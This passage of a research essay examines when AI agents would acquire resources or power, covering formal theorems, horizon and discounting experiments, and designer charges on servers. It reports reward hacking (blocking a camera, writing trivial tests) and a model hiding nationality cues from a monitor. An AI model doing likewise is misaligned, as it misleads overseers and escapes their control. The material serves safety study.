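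A "cheap lunch" is a series of actions in one region that may need resources to start but always returns what the agent put in, and at some point produces more. Solar panels are one example. Suppose the agent is indifferent to a region, so that nothing that happens there changes its utility. Suppose also that a cheap lunch in that region would supply the resources for a plan elsewhere that is better than anything the agent could do elsewhere without them. Theorem 2 then shows that every optimal plan extracts resources from the region.

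In the proof, a plan that extracts nothing can do no better elsewhere than the best result available without extra resources. Combining the cheap lunch with the better plan beats that result, and the agent loses nothing in the region it does not care about.

Theorem 3 covers an agent that does care about the region. Let Δ*u* be the difference in utility between the region's best and worst possible states. If the improvement elsewhere is greater than Δ*u*, every optimal plan still extracts resources from the region, because the agent can lose at most Δ*u* there.

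An objection to taking resources is much more robust if it grows with the amount taken. Suppose a region contains 1,000 units of some resource, and each would add 0.5 to the agent's utility elsewhere. If the agent loses a fixed 20 for disturbing the region, it will not do so for 30 units, which would add only 15, but it will for all 1,000, which would add 500. If it instead loses 0.6 for each unit taken, no quantity is worth taking. Theorem 3 does not apply in that case, because the most the agent could lose in the region is 600, more than the 500 it could gain.

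The theorems leave out time almost entirely. Utility depends only on the final state, and the agent decides when to stop, with no discounting or deadline. A cheap lunch that takes a million steps to yield its return is therefore as good as one that takes ten. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad 2024) restates the model with utility summed over all the steps, but in the original a poor state along the way does not reduce the agent's utility. The theorems therefore do not show what a less patient agent would do.

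Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the theorems with a toy world called the Bit Universe. Each region is a row of bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X, which stands for disorder. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which permanently turns it into an X and yields one unit of energy. It can also spend one unit of energy to flip a 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0. Its utility is the number of 1s, weighted by region.

If the agent gives one region zero weight and there are enough 0s elsewhere to turn into 1s, it burns every bit in that region, or all but one. If the weight is above zero, the agent still interferes, leaving at most one 0 in the region, because it can burn one 0 to turn another into a 1. A high weight protects the 1s, since the agent gains from burning a 1 only if the energy creates a more valuable 1 somewhere else. But inhabitants who liked a particular pattern of 0s and 1s would lose it at any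 weight.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares in effect make a claim about the break-even price for real agents. They argue that anyone who expects a powerful AI system with no preferences about people to leave them alone must show that the resources where people live are not worth the cost of taking. They find this implausible because each square metre of land receives roughly 10 million joules of sunlight a day and holds about 100 million joules of chemical energy in plants and other living things. These figures measure the benefit, but their only evidence about the cost is that humans have managed to extract a surplus from the same environment. That is reasonable evidence that the cost can be low, but it does not establish the cost to an AI system that people are trying to stop.

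### Patience and power

Turner and colleagues do include time in their model. Their agents earn rewards at every step and discount later ones. Their theorems concern which actions are best under most reward functions, which are ways of assigning rewards to situations. They measure a position's power by the reward an optimal agent could collect from there, averaged across many possible reward functions.

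In one of their examples, an agent can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right, or shut down for good. Each room has two places, and the agent can move between them. In the right-hand room it can stay in either place, but in the left-hand room it can stay in only one and must leave the other at once. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, a place in the right-hand room has a power of 0.67 at any discount factor, and shutdown has 0.5. The power of the place where the agent can stay in the left-hand room falls from 0.67 when the discount factor is close to 0 to 0.58 when it is close to 1, because a patient agent can spend at most half its time in the other place. That limit doesn't matter to an agent that cares only about the next step.

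When the discount factor is 0 and every place has the same chance of a high reward, the agent is equally likely to go left or right. Turner and colleagues prove some results for every discount factor, but these require close symmetries between the options. Their results for agents that maximise average reward apply to many more environments. They also show that if an action gains strictly more power at a discount factor of 1, it does so at all discount factors close enough to 1.

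None of these moves has a price, so the theorems do not show how much reward an agent would give up for a better position. Turner and colleagues warn that even without prices, gaining power can be a detour for most reward functions. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) also shows that as the power at stake increases, a larger share of the possible settings of a decision-making procedure lead to power-seeking.

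Tarsney treats power as the range of results an agent can bring about, including results it can only make more or less probable. An all-purpose resource such as money might extend this range in every direction. Tarsney proves that if it does, any agent that maximises expected utility will strictly prefer to have the resource and will accept some risk to get it, unless the agent values every outcome equally.

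How much risk an agent should accept to gain power depends on its goal. Suppose the agent's best and worst possible outcomes have utilities of 1 and 0, its present position is worth 0.8, and a more powerful position is worth 0.9. If a failed attempt leads to the worst outcome, the attempt is worthwhile as long as the risk of failure is below about 11 per cent. If the more powerful position is worth only 0.801, the limit falls to about 0.1 per cent. Tarsney's result guarantees that the limit is above zero, but the agent might still hardly ever take the chance.

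Tarsney has doubts about ranking options by power when a choice gains the agent some options and loses it others, as most real choices do. His example is a pair of options that appeal to different kinds of agent. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. The first option lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The second lets it raise the probability of one outcome to 25 per cent, leaving the rest at about 8 per cent each. An agent that dislikes one outcome and is content with the others should choose the first option, which makes a satisfactory result certain instead of about 92 per cent likely. An agent that wants just one outcome should choose the second, which gives it a 25 per cent chance of that outcome instead of about 11 per cent.

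The prediction is stronger if an agent has a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Such power would help with nearly every goal. If an agent's present position is worth 0.1 and absolute power is worth 1, the agent should accept up to a 90 per cent risk of ending with 0. If its present position is worth 0.95, it should accept at most a 5 per cent risk. Tarsney therefore expects the argument to have little predictive value for agents in a world like the present one, where seeking power is risky and no one can hope for near-complete control.

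### Useful, but at what price?

Thorstad objects that many arguments about power-seeking conflate three claims. The first is that things such as money or power would help agents achieve many different goals, the second is that many agents are likely to pursue those things, and the third is that they would pursue them far enough to take control from humanity permanently. The argument for catastrophic risk depends on the third claim, but its defenders often establish only the first. An agent's other goals may stop it long before it has as much power as it could use, just as Thorstad's scruples rule out robbing a bank.

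In his 2024 paper, Thorstad applies this to Benson-Tilsen and Soares. An agent with no concern for people would, unsurprisingly, take their resources. It is harder to say what an agent that does care about them would do, and the result depends on the weight it gives each region. Thorstad argues that designers choose these weights, so they could give a high weight to the region where people live, and the agent would then prefer to move resources into it. He also mentions ways to make an agent less willing to accept harmful trade-offs, including risk aversion, absolute prohibitions on some actions, and upper limits on utility.

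The last of these works only if the designer applies it to the right quantity. Suppose an agent's utility rises with its total reward but can never exceed 1. A server that costs 20 and saves 500 still raises the total, and therefore the utility, so the agent buys it as it would without the ceiling. The ceiling can change the agent's choice when harm to people is a separate term, subtracted from the capped utility. If the agent loses 2 units of utility for taking something from people, and nothing it gains can raise its utility by more than 1, it will not take anything, however long its horizon.

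Risk aversion has little effect on a purchase with a certain return, but it can prevent gambles. Suppose an agent can pay 20 for a 1 per cent chance of 3,000. The gamble has an expected return of 30, so an agent that maximises expected reward accepts it. If the agent's utility for a total of *x* is instead 1 − e^(−*x*/100), winning raises its utility by at most 1, while losing 20 lowers it by 0.22. The agent refuses because it has a 99 per cent chance of losing. The same aversion would stop an agent from paying a million for a server whose value depended on an extremely long and unlikely run.

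Thorstad makes a different objection to the theorems of Turner and colleagues, which rest on counting how many reward functions favour each action. Suppose the designer replaces the shutdown state with a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it only counts sheep. By the same method, most reward functions would now favour going there. Thorstad argues that either the danger has an easy remedy or counting possible reward functions does not show what a real agent will do. Training makes some reward functions far more likely than others.

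Defenders can reply that they do not need to predict every agent's behaviour. Tarsney remarks that a 50 per cent chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about. Defenders can also accept that agents have scruples and point to Theorem 3. If an agent's concern for people is worth a fixed amount to it, a sufficiently valuable opportunity will outweigh that concern, and a highly capable agent is likely to find more valuable opportunities than a weak one. An agent that gives a region the high weight that Thorstad recommends may also reorganise it to suit its own idea of what is good there.

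The break-even condition makes both sides' claims more precise. A resource is useful if *b* is greater than zero, but it may still be worth very little to an agent that discounts heavily or has only a small use for it. How many units the agent acquires depends on how quickly the benefit diminishes with each additional unit. Thorstad is therefore right that usefulness alone doesn't determine how much power an agent will seek or the highest price it will accept, and the defenders are right that a longer horizon raises that price as long as the benefit lasts.

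Whether an agent takes a resource can then depend on the form of its reluctance. Suppose an agent would gain 0.5 per step by taking over someone else's server. If its reluctance is equivalent to a single loss of 1,000 units on taking it, the agent will take the server when its horizon exceeds 2,000 steps. If its reluctance is equivalent to losing 0.6 at every step it keeps the server, it will never take it. An agent under an absolute prohibition would also never take it, and would not need to calculate. None of the three agents would take the server in a test that lasted 500 steps, so they would behave identically.

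The arithmetic cannot show which of these a trained system would resemble, or whether the system weighs costs against benefits this way at all. In Sienicki and Sienicki's similarly conditional view, whether extra resources become valuable to a system depends on its objective, environment and constraints, and it does not follow that every capable system must seek power.

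## Whether trained agents weigh price against future returns

A trained agent has learned from rewards that cover only part of the future. The training horizon is the span of later rewards that the algorithm credits to an action. The working horizon, which can differ, is how far ahead the agent considers returns when it makes choices after deployment.

### After the episode ends

Suppose every training episode lasts 30 steps and the agent can buy the server only at the first step. Buying it costs 20 and saves 15 by the end of the episode, so the agent scores 5 less than in an otherwise identical episode where it declines. The algorithm therefore makes declining more likely, because the score excludes savings after step 30.

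Suppose the agent now runs a service for 1,000 steps, where buying the server would gain it 480. Its behavior in training fits at least two rules: never buy servers, or buy a server if at least 40 steps remain. Both rules earn the same reward in 30-step episodes, so training on those episodes does not favor either. Which rule the agent has learned depends on its earlier training and on what it can observe. For example, it cannot follow the second rule if it cannot tell how long a run will last.

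Varying the episode length would help test whether an agent weighs price against future returns. If episodes ranged from 20 to 100 steps and the agent could see the length, it would score higher by buying only in the longer ones. But it could still do this with a crude rule, such as buying only when an episode is longer than 40 steps. If the price then rose to 300 in an episode of 1,000 steps, buying would still be worthwhile, but a cut-off learned at a price of 20 would not help the agent decide.

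There are reasons to expect a working horizon longer than the training horizon, especially in language models. They are trained on a great deal of text about investment before anyone trains them on a task, and their instructions may state how long a job will last. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) notes that models trained only to predict the next piece of text still write coherent paragraphs. It also warns that if developers succeed in giving a model a "character", the model may pursue long-range strategies that its reinforcement learning never encouraged.

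However, training on short episodes changes the same network that holds this general knowledge, and may weaken the model's earlier habit of investing. Short episodes also don't correct bad estimates of distant returns. An agent that overvalues a server's savings at step 500 is never penalized for the error if every episode ends before then.

The discount factor likewise affects a trained agent's choices only through the behaviour that training reinforced. The training algorithm uses a value such as 0.95 in its calculations, but the finished agent does not refer to that value when choosing an action.

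### A detour worth a second box

Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the effect of the training horizon in a small grid world called Camera Dropbox. Most versions are four-by-four grids with one agent, two boxes and a hole in the bottom left corner. A camera points along the bottom row towards the hole. The designer wants the agent to push one box into the hole, and the episode ends when the camera detects this. But if the agent first pushes a box in front of the camera, it can get both boxes into the hole.

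The agent earns 1 for each box and loses 0.01 at every step, and an episode lasts at most 50 steps. Blocking the camera is structured like an investment, because the agent accepts the penalty for extra steps now to make a second reward possible later. It is also reward hacking, which means earning a high reward through behaviour the designer does not want. A separate score, hidden from the agent, gives 1 for the first box and subtracts 1 for each further box, so blocking the camera to earn a second reward lowers that score from 1 to 0.

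If the detour adds *k* steps, it changes the agent's total by

1 − 0.01*k*,

so a second box justifies up to 100 extra steps. No episode is that long. The step charges for an entire episode come to at most 0.5, half the value of one box, so an agent that counts the whole episode should take the detour whenever it has time to finish. To deter a detour of 20 extra steps, the designer would have to charge more than 0.05 per step, five times the actual rate.

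The main experiments used value iteration, which calculates the best achievable total from every position, looking one step further ahead each round. If the calculation stops after *M* rounds, the agent plans *M* steps ahead and ignores everything later. Farquhar and colleagues varied *M* from 1 to 50 and kept the charge at 0.01.

Suppose that from some starting position the agent needs 8 steps to deliver one box, or 20 to block the camera and deliver both. With a horizon below 8, the only rewards within the horizon are step penalties, so the agent has no reason to head for the hole. With a horizon between 8 and 19, it delivers one box for a total reward of 0.92. At 20, the horizon is long enough to include the second delivery, so the agent blocks the camera and delivers both boxes for a total of 1.80. The experiments showed the same progression from failure to the intended behaviour to reward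 hacking. The thresholds depend on where the agent and boxes start, so hacking spreads to more starting positions as the horizon *M* increases.

An agent with a horizon of one step needs help to do anything useful. Farquhar and colleagues gave it an approval reward, which is an overseer's estimate of how much each action improves the agent's prospects. They simulated the overseer's estimates using the value of each position to an agent that does the task as intended. With accurate approval, the one-step agent delivered a single box and left the camera alone. When they added random errors to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do well, though even with large errors some horizons gave good results without hacking. With no approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task, but it avoided hacking better than an agent with very noisy approval.

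In another version, the grid held four semi-transparent boxes, and the agent needed one, two or three of them to block the camera. When it had to move more boxes, it started hacking only at longer horizons, probably because the longer detour didn't fit within shorter ones. Moving more boxes also adds step charges before the extra reward arrives, but these remain small beside a reward of 1, so Camera Dropbox is only weak evidence about prices, though it is good evidence about horizons.

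A longer horizon does not always lead to a higher total. Farquhar and colleagues construct a three-step problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 and an agent that looks two steps ahead earns −91. The second agent takes the bad path because it looks better over two steps, and the agent does not look far enough ahead to detect the loss at the end. A short horizon does not rule out long schemes either. If the first part of a scheme earns a high reward by itself, a short-sighted agent may carry it out for that reason, and the rest may then be close enough for the agent to pursue.

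### What a learning agent did

Value iteration calculates the best plan exactly, so those results follow almost directly from the reward. Farquhar and colleagues also trained neural networks on Camera Dropbox with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. In ordinary training, they credited each action with all the rewards that followed it in the episode. For the short-horizon version, they split the recorded episodes into single steps and credited each action only with that step's reward and approval.

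Heath (2026) calculated these figures in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* from data the original team released. After ordinary training, the agents hacked in 91.5 per cent of cases and delivered one box as intended in 7.7 per cent. After one-step training, they hacked in no cases and behaved as intended in 99.9 per cent.

The short-horizon agents still acted in full episodes, so they had time to fetch both boxes, but their working horizon stayed close to the one used in training. Farquhar and colleagues then started one-step training from a network that already hacked every time. It unlearned the detour in about as many training steps as an untrained network needed to learn the task. Short-horizon training can therefore remove an investment habit as well as avoid creating one, at least in a small network trained only on a grid world.

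Heath replaced the perfect approval with approval from simple classifiers trained on examples. The best of these agents never hacked, but it did the task as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments. Heath notes that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. Anyone who tests a price on resources faces the same problem, since an agent may decline to buy a server only because it has not learned to use one.

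### Preparing the next step in a language task

The same team gave language models two-step tasks in which the model's work in the first step could make the second easier. In one task, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. In the first step, the model earned a reward for valid and correct tests, with a tenth of the weight of the second step's reward. In the second step, it earned a reward for the share of its own tests that the program passed, minus a small penalty for each character of code.

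With ordinary training, part of the credit for passing the tests went to the step that wrote them. After about 500 training steps, the model was writing the same trivial test ten times. When asked for a program that sorts a list, for example, it tested only a list already in order, so a program that returned its input unchanged passed every time. When each step of the task received credit only for its own reward, the model wrote more varied tests. Its training reward was lower, but it did better on held-out tests.

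In the other task, the model summarised a loan application and then decided whether to accept it based only on the summary. The researchers built the data so that the applicant's nationality always predicted the right answer, while income and expenses predicted it 70 per cent of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one lost 1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4. A monitor deducted up to 1 for any mention of nationality in the summary. With ordinary training, the model scored above 0.4, and its summaries almost never triggered the monitor. It had learned to describe otherwise identical applicants in a warmer or colder tone according to nationality, and to base its decision on that tone.

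Early in training, this worked even when an untrained copy of the model read the summaries. Later, the trained model got more use out of its own summaries than the copy could. By then, the summaries it wrote in the first step were fully useful only because of what it had learned to do in the second. This follows the pattern of an investment, but the model gave up almost nothing to write the summaries, so the experiment does not show what price would have stopped it from writing them.

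In one run of the loan experiments, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's deduction, so the model would have gained by naming the nationality. The model still hid it. Farquhar and colleagues think it was already unlikely to mention nationality before training, and so rarely tried doing so. A reward or penalty changes behaviour only if the agent sometimes takes the action it applies to. This is also why some models in the tool-use experiments never learned to make calls that were worth their price.

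A one-step training horizon doesn't stop an agent from pursuing future returns if the reward already includes them. In one version of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen copy of the model make the decision that followed each summary, then used the score it received as the approval for that summary. The hidden signals returned because each step's reward now included the result of the next, even though the model was still learning from one step at a time.

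The server example shows the same effect. An agent that counts only the current step's reward would lose 19.5 by buying at a price of 20. If an overseer expects the server to be useful and adds 30 for the purchase, the agent gains 10.5 and buys. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the true value of the agent's future rewards under the best plan, this kind of agent acts exactly as well as one that counts all future rewards. It will make every purchase that is worth its price, provided that the overseer can tell which ones are.

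### A discount charges for every turn

Language-model agents usually receive their reward at the end of a task, after many turns. If the training algorithm discounts that reward, each additional turn reduces the credit for everything before it. The agent therefore learns as if each turn had a price, even though no designer set one.

*ProCredit* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls this a length tax and calculates its size. If an agent adds a turn that changes nothing, such as a look-up whose result it never uses, every later reward arrives one turn later. The credit for each earlier turn falls by (1 − γ) times the discounted value of the rewards still to come, where γ is the discount factor. When γ is 0.95, the reduction is 5 per cent of that value per added turn. The tax is the same if the added turn is useful.

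Ma and colleagues trained models with 4, 9 and 35 billion parameters in AppWorld, a set of simulated apps in which an agent carries out requests such as rearranging alarms. An attempt ended after 50 turns or when the model signaled that it had finished. After each turn, executable checks measured how much of the task was complete, and the model received credit for progress as well as for success. They repeated the training with discount factors of 0.95 and 1, three times for each model.

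Without discounting, the models completed 71.5, 78.2 and 78.7 per cent of the test tasks, from smallest to largest. With a discount factor of 0.95, they completed 68.5, 68.2 and 65.1 per cent. Under a second training method that used the same progress rewards, discounting lowered the completion rate by 17 points for the largest model, 5.5 for the middle one and almost nothing for the smallest.

The 9-billion-parameter model shows where the losses fell. The table sorts tasks by how often a model trained without progress rewards completed them.

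| Tasks | Turns, no discounting | Turns, factor of 0.95 | Success, no discounting | Success, factor of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 16.4 | 14.0 | 95.2% | 88.6% |
| Medium | 21.5 | 18.0 | 78.7% | 64.8% |
| Hard | 31.2 | 24.1 | 19.4% | 9.8% |

On hard tasks, the discounted model took about a quarter fewer turns and succeeded half as often. With a discount factor of 0.95, the effective horizon is 20 turns, which covers most of an easy task but not of a hard one. The drop in success means that some of the missing turns were worth taking, but it is unclear how many were look-ups or checks that would have helped later.

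The recorded attempts also show that the pressure comes from discounting. When every attempt at a task had succeeded, the shortest received the highest average credit in more than 90 per cent of cases. When Ma and colleagues recalculated the credit for the same attempts without discounting, the shortest ranked highest in between 5 and 16 per cent of cases.

An agent that maximises only the discounted chance of success benefits from one more turn if that turn raises the chance by more than about 5.3 per cent of its current value, for example from 50 to above 52.6 per cent. Ten more turns would have to raise it from 50 to above 83.5 per cent. In *ProCredit* the discount applied to only one of the two parts of each turn's credit, so the actual pressure to use fewer turns was weaker.

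*IterResearch* (Chen, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) used a discount to make a research agent more efficient. Its 30-billion-parameter model searches the web and rewrites a report as it goes, and a correct final answer earns a reward of 1, discounted for each turn before it. Across six benchmarks, the model averaged 18.04 turns and 49.1 per cent accuracy, compared with 19.13 turns and 48.3 per cent for the same model trained without the discount. Before reinforcement learning, when it had been trained only on examples, the model averaged 16.45 turns and 45.5 per cent. Reinforcement learning therefore made the model take more turns, and the discount removed about two-fifths of that increase with no visible loss of accuracy.

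The two results are compatible if the discounts differ in strength. Over 20 turns, a factor of 0.95 reduces a final reward by 64 per cent, while a factor of 0.995 reduces it by about 10 per cent. A weak discount can remove idle turns while still leaving most useful ones worth taking.

A discount in training also does not fix how long the finished agent will work. When Chen and colleagues allowed up to 2,048 turns on BrowseComp, a benchmark whose questions need long searches, the agent used 80 on average. It had learned to work quickly without learning to stop at a particular turn.

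A discount also deters detours differently from a fixed step charge. Suppose the Camera Dropbox agent had no step charge but had a discount factor of 0.95, and both boxes reached the hole at the end of the detour. Two boxes after *k* extra steps beat one box now if 2 × 0.95^*k* is greater than 1, so the detour would be worthwhile only up to 13 extra steps, compared with 100 under the charge of 0.01. With a factor of 0.995, the limit would be 138. If the designer made each box worth 10 instead of 1, the limit under the fixed charge would rise tenfold, but the limits under the discounts would not change.

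### Money now or money later

Some researchers measure the working horizon more directly, by asking language models to choose between a smaller sum soon and a larger sum later. In *EconEvals*, Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models released between May 2024 and November 2025 to choose, on behalf of a user, between 100 dollars at once and a larger amount after one month, six months, one year or five years. They varied the later amount in small increments, repeated each question 20 times, and swapped the order of the options in half the repetitions. They then found the yearly interest rate that best fitted all of each model's choices.

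The rates ranged from 3.8 per cent for GPT-5 mini to 11.4 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A reliability score, equal to 1 when every choice fits a single rate, was between 0.75 and 0.98 and tended to be higher for newer models. Giving the user a name from a list of 36 made almost no difference.

These rates are low for an agent at work. The table shows them as the share of a reward's value that an agent would lose by waiting.

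| Discounting | After 8 hours | After 30 days | After one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.8% a year | 0.003% | 0.3% | 3.7% |
| 11.4% a year | 0.01% | 0.9% | 10.8% |

A rate of 11.4 per cent a year is about 0.03 per cent a day, or a daily discount factor of 0.9997. If the server saved 0.5 a day, this discounting would lengthen its payback time from 40 days to 41. Over a year, it would lower the break-even price from 182.5 to 172.5. Its effect on a task that takes an afternoon would be too small to measure. The effective horizon at this rate is nearly nine years, compared with 20 minutes for a discount factor of 0.95 per one-minute turn.

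These models may not invest patiently in resources for their own tasks. The questions were about a user's money, for which a sensible answer is close to the interest rate on a savings account. A model may give that answer because it has read about interest rates, but still rush a programming task because its training rewarded short attempts.

Fish and colleagues also tested whether models could apply an interest rate they were given. They told 15 of the models that the user wanted decisions consistent with a particular rate, between 1 and 20 per cent, and offered amounts close to the point where the two options would be equally good. Each model's average score was at least 0.94 out of 1. This supports the view that instructions can set a language model's planning horizon. If an operator tells a model to plan for the next three years, the model may make purchases that were never rewarded in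 training.

### When the choices do not add up

Smaller models handle explicit deadlines much less well. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) offered 30 models a choice between 20,000 dollars in six months and a much larger sum, up to 500,000 dollars, in ten years. Some questions set a deadline of between one and five years, which only the smaller sum could meet. An agent that applied the deadline would therefore take the smaller sum, however large the other was. This is the simplest case of the break-even rule, in which a benefit that begins after the horizon is worth nothing.

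Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, chose the sum that could not arrive before the deadline in 47 to 53 per cent of these questions. Its choices split almost evenly because they depended on the order in which the options appeared. The size of the larger sum had almost no effect. Without a deadline, its preference stayed the same when the order changed, so a test without deadlines would have made its choices look better reasoned than they were.

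Only models from the leading developers, including the Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and GPT-5.4, chose correctly 95 to 100 per cent of the time. The smaller Claude models did so with a simple two-way rule that failed at longer horizons. An agent could learn a similarly crude cut-off from episodes of 20 to 100 steps, and it would give the right answers only while the question stayed the same.

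Rios-Sialer and colleagues also used a standard questionnaire of 27 money choices, for which researchers usually assume hyperbolic discounting. Under this assumption, a sum that arrives after *D* days is worth 1/(1 + *kD*) of its amount, and a higher *k* means less patience. The language models had a *k* below 0.005, compared with about 0.013 for people. At 0.005, a sum would lose 13 per cent of its value in 30 days and 65 per cent in a year, far more than the rates in *EconEvals* imply. Language models therefore appear more patient than people on both measures, but the size of the discount depends heavily on the models and the questions. Asking a model to reason in writing first made the 4-billion-parameter model less patient and an 8-billion-parameter model more patient. Even at a *k* of 0.005, an eight-hour delay reduces a sum's value by only about 0.2 per cent.

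The researchers then examined Qwen3-4B's internal activity and found that it ordered time horizons from seconds to centuries. It therefore contained information about the deadline that the model did not use in its choices. Adding a suitable pattern to the activity partway through the network raised the odds that the model would favour a long-term option over a short-term one by a factor of about 3.4. Its open-ended answers also shifted from immediate problems to long-range strategy. The opposite pattern shifted the model towards the short term, and stronger additions made the text worse. It is therefore possible to change how far ahead a trained model appears to look without changing its training episodes, its discount factor or any price.

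### Spending early in longer runs

Running a business takes many decisions, unlike a single choice between two sums of money, and an agent has to notice for itself that an early expense could bring returns later. The procurement task in *EconEvals* gives a model 100 rounds to buy equipment within a budget. The model knows the prices but has to find out by experiment how well each product works. Trying an unfamiliar combination is an investment in information, because what the model learns in round 5 can improve its purchases in the remaining 95.

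The models were instructed to explore thoroughly. At the two harder levels, o3-mini tried fewer different combinations than o4-mini, which tried fewer than Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, so newer models experimented more. But Fish and colleagues found no clear link between how much a model explored and how well it scored. Scores differed partly because the four models that reason at length before answering were better at fitting purchases into the budget than the four that do not.

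As in the football-management and trading games, a model must not only be willing to spend early but also judge what the spending will return.

None of the three games tested whether early spending changes with the length of the run. A model might cut its investment near the end because it has calculated the remaining return, or because it is following advice about such games from its training data. Comparing runs of 10, 20 and 40 years would help distinguish these explanations, as would changing the price of a facility.

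The next table sets out what each experiment changed, including the small network that learned to use tools at various prices.

| Experiment | Price or size of return | Horizon | Does the agent keep a resource? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network choosing tools | Price from 0 to 1 per call | Fixed | No |
| Camera Dropbox | Fixed at 0.01 per step | 1 to 50 steps | Yes, a blocked camera |
| Writing tests, loan decisions | Fixed | One step or two | Only its own earlier text |
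| App tasks in *ProCredit* | No explicit price | Discount factor of 0.95 or 1 | Not measured |
| Web research in *IterResearch* | No explicit price | Discounted or not | Not measured |
| Money choices in *EconEvals* | Later sum varied | Delay from one month to five years | No |
| Money choices with a deadline | Later sum varied | Deadline varied | No |
| Procurement and football games | Fixed | Fixed | Yes, information or facilities |

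When experiments varied the price at a fixed horizon, or the horizon at a fixed price, behaviour mostly changed in the direction the break-even rule predicts. The two sets of money choices varied both the return and the time, but each choice led to a single payment. None of these experiments offered a trained agent a lasting resource, such as the server, at several prices and over several horizons. So the rule's most specific prediction, that doubling an undiscounted horizon doubles the price an agent will pay, has not been directly tested in a trained agent.

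## Choosing a charge and testing it

Without direct evidence of how a trained agent will respond to a price on a lasting resource, a designer has to estimate the break-even price, use that estimate to choose a charge, and test the agent before relying on it.

### An audit of the server's price

Suppose a designer tried the price of 20 in 30-step episodes, saw the agent refuse the server, and kept the price. The agent will now run the service for 1,000 steps at a time.

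The audit starts with a list of everything the agent can acquire at one step and still use at a later one. This agent's list includes servers, stored results, passwords to other systems, money in an account and any copies of itself it can start. If only servers carry a charge, the agent may acquire something else on the list instead.

The designer next estimates the benefit, wear and growth of each resource. Suppose the designer compares trial runs with and without an extra server, in busy and quiet periods, and estimates the benefit at between 0.4 and 0.5 per step. A designer who mainly wants to prevent purchases should use 0.5, because a charge based on too low an estimate may not deter any purchases. This server neither wears out nor helps the agent get more servers.

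The horizon should be the longest one the agent may act on, which can be much longer than a training episode. An operator may extend a run or tell the agent to plan for the whole year. Servers may also stay in place from one run to the next.

The break-even price is 0.5 × 30 = 15 in the original test and 0.5 × 1,000 = 500 in the new job. The price of 20 was 5 above break-even in the test but is 480 below it in the new job. It would have failed in any run longer than 40 steps, so a test slightly longer than the original would have exposed the problem.

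### Comparing the charges

The designer may have good reasons to keep the agent from holding servers that save only 0.5 per step, such as that they are hard to monitor. But suppose the agent sometimes gets an urgent 30-step job with heavy traffic, in which a server would save 5 per step, or 150 in total. A good charge would permit this purchase while still deterring the ordinary one.

A one-off price of 510 deters the ordinary purchase over 1,000 steps. It also blocks the urgent one, because over 30 steps a server would have to save more than 17 per step to be worth buying. If the operator later extends the runs to 1,100 steps, the break-even price rises to 550 and the agent starts buying.

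A holding charge of 0.6 per step deters the ordinary purchase at every horizon, while a charge of 0.4 doesn't deter it at any horizon. At 0.6, the agent still buys a server for the urgent job, gains 132, and gives the server up when traffic returns to normal. However, the designer has to track what the agent holds at every step, including servers it has passed to another agent.

A charge can also rise with the number of units. Suppose the total charge for *x* servers is 10*x*². The next small fraction of a server then costs 20*x* per unit, and the agent buys until this equals the saving over its horizon:

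20*x* = 0.5*n*.

This gives 0.75 servers for a horizon of 30 steps and 25 for 1,000. If the agent can buy only whole servers, it buys one at 30 steps, because the first costs 10 and saves 15. The charge reduces buying but doesn't stop it, and doubling the horizon doubles the quantity. A steeper charge limits buying more. If the first server costs 20 and each further one costs twice the previous one, the agent buys 5 at 1,000 steps and 8 at 10,000.

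Rising charges give the agent a reason to split its purchases among copies of itself. Under the 10*x*² charge, one agent with 25 servers would pay 6,250, but 25 copies with one server each would pay only 250 in total. The designer should therefore base the charge on the combined number of servers held by all the copies.

A cap limits the quantity directly. With a cap of ten and a price of 20, the agent buys ten servers whether it looks 1,000 steps ahead or a million. An eleventh would still gain it 480 over 1,000 steps, so it has a reason to get around the cap, perhaps by choosing larger servers. If the designer enforces the cap with a penalty and catches one breach in ten, the penalty has to exceed 4,800. If software refuses the eleventh request instead, the designer doesn't need to calculate a penalty.

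A lease limits how long the benefit lasts. If 20 units buy the use of a server for 30 steps, each lease saves the agent 15 units, a net loss of 5, however many times it renews, so the original price works at every horizon. It would fail if the lease lasted more than 40 steps or if renewals were cheap. At 10 units per renewal, the agent would break even after two terms and gain 5 units from each later one. The agent might also use a leased server to produce something that outlasts the lease, such as a store of worked-out results, so the list of resources should include such products too.

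The designer could also leave the price at 20 and train the agent with a one-step horizon. The agent would then refuse the server even for the urgent job, unless an overseer rewarded the purchase in advance, as in MONA. Farquhar and colleagues prove that this kind of agent has no incentive to influence later rewards, though it still has an incentive to influence the overseer's approval. It might, for example, exaggerate the traffic it expects.

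The agent would also learn only the investments that its overseer can recognise as good. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this limitation with a move by AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Top players first thought the move was a blunder and later recognised it as brilliant. The method also does not prevent an agent from earning undeserved reward in a single step. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend it for the systems of 2025, because they considered the risks it addresses still limited.

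The table compares the remedies when 500 ordinary servers are for sale and the agent does not discount.

| Charge | Bought over 30 steps | Bought over 1,000 steps | Buys for the urgent job? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-off price of 20 | 0 | 500 | Yes |
| One-off price of 510 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Holding charge of 0.6 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Holding charge of 0.4 | 500 | 500 | Yes |
| 10*x*² for *x* servers | 1 | 25 | Yes |
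| Price of 20, cap of ten | 0 | 10 | Yes |
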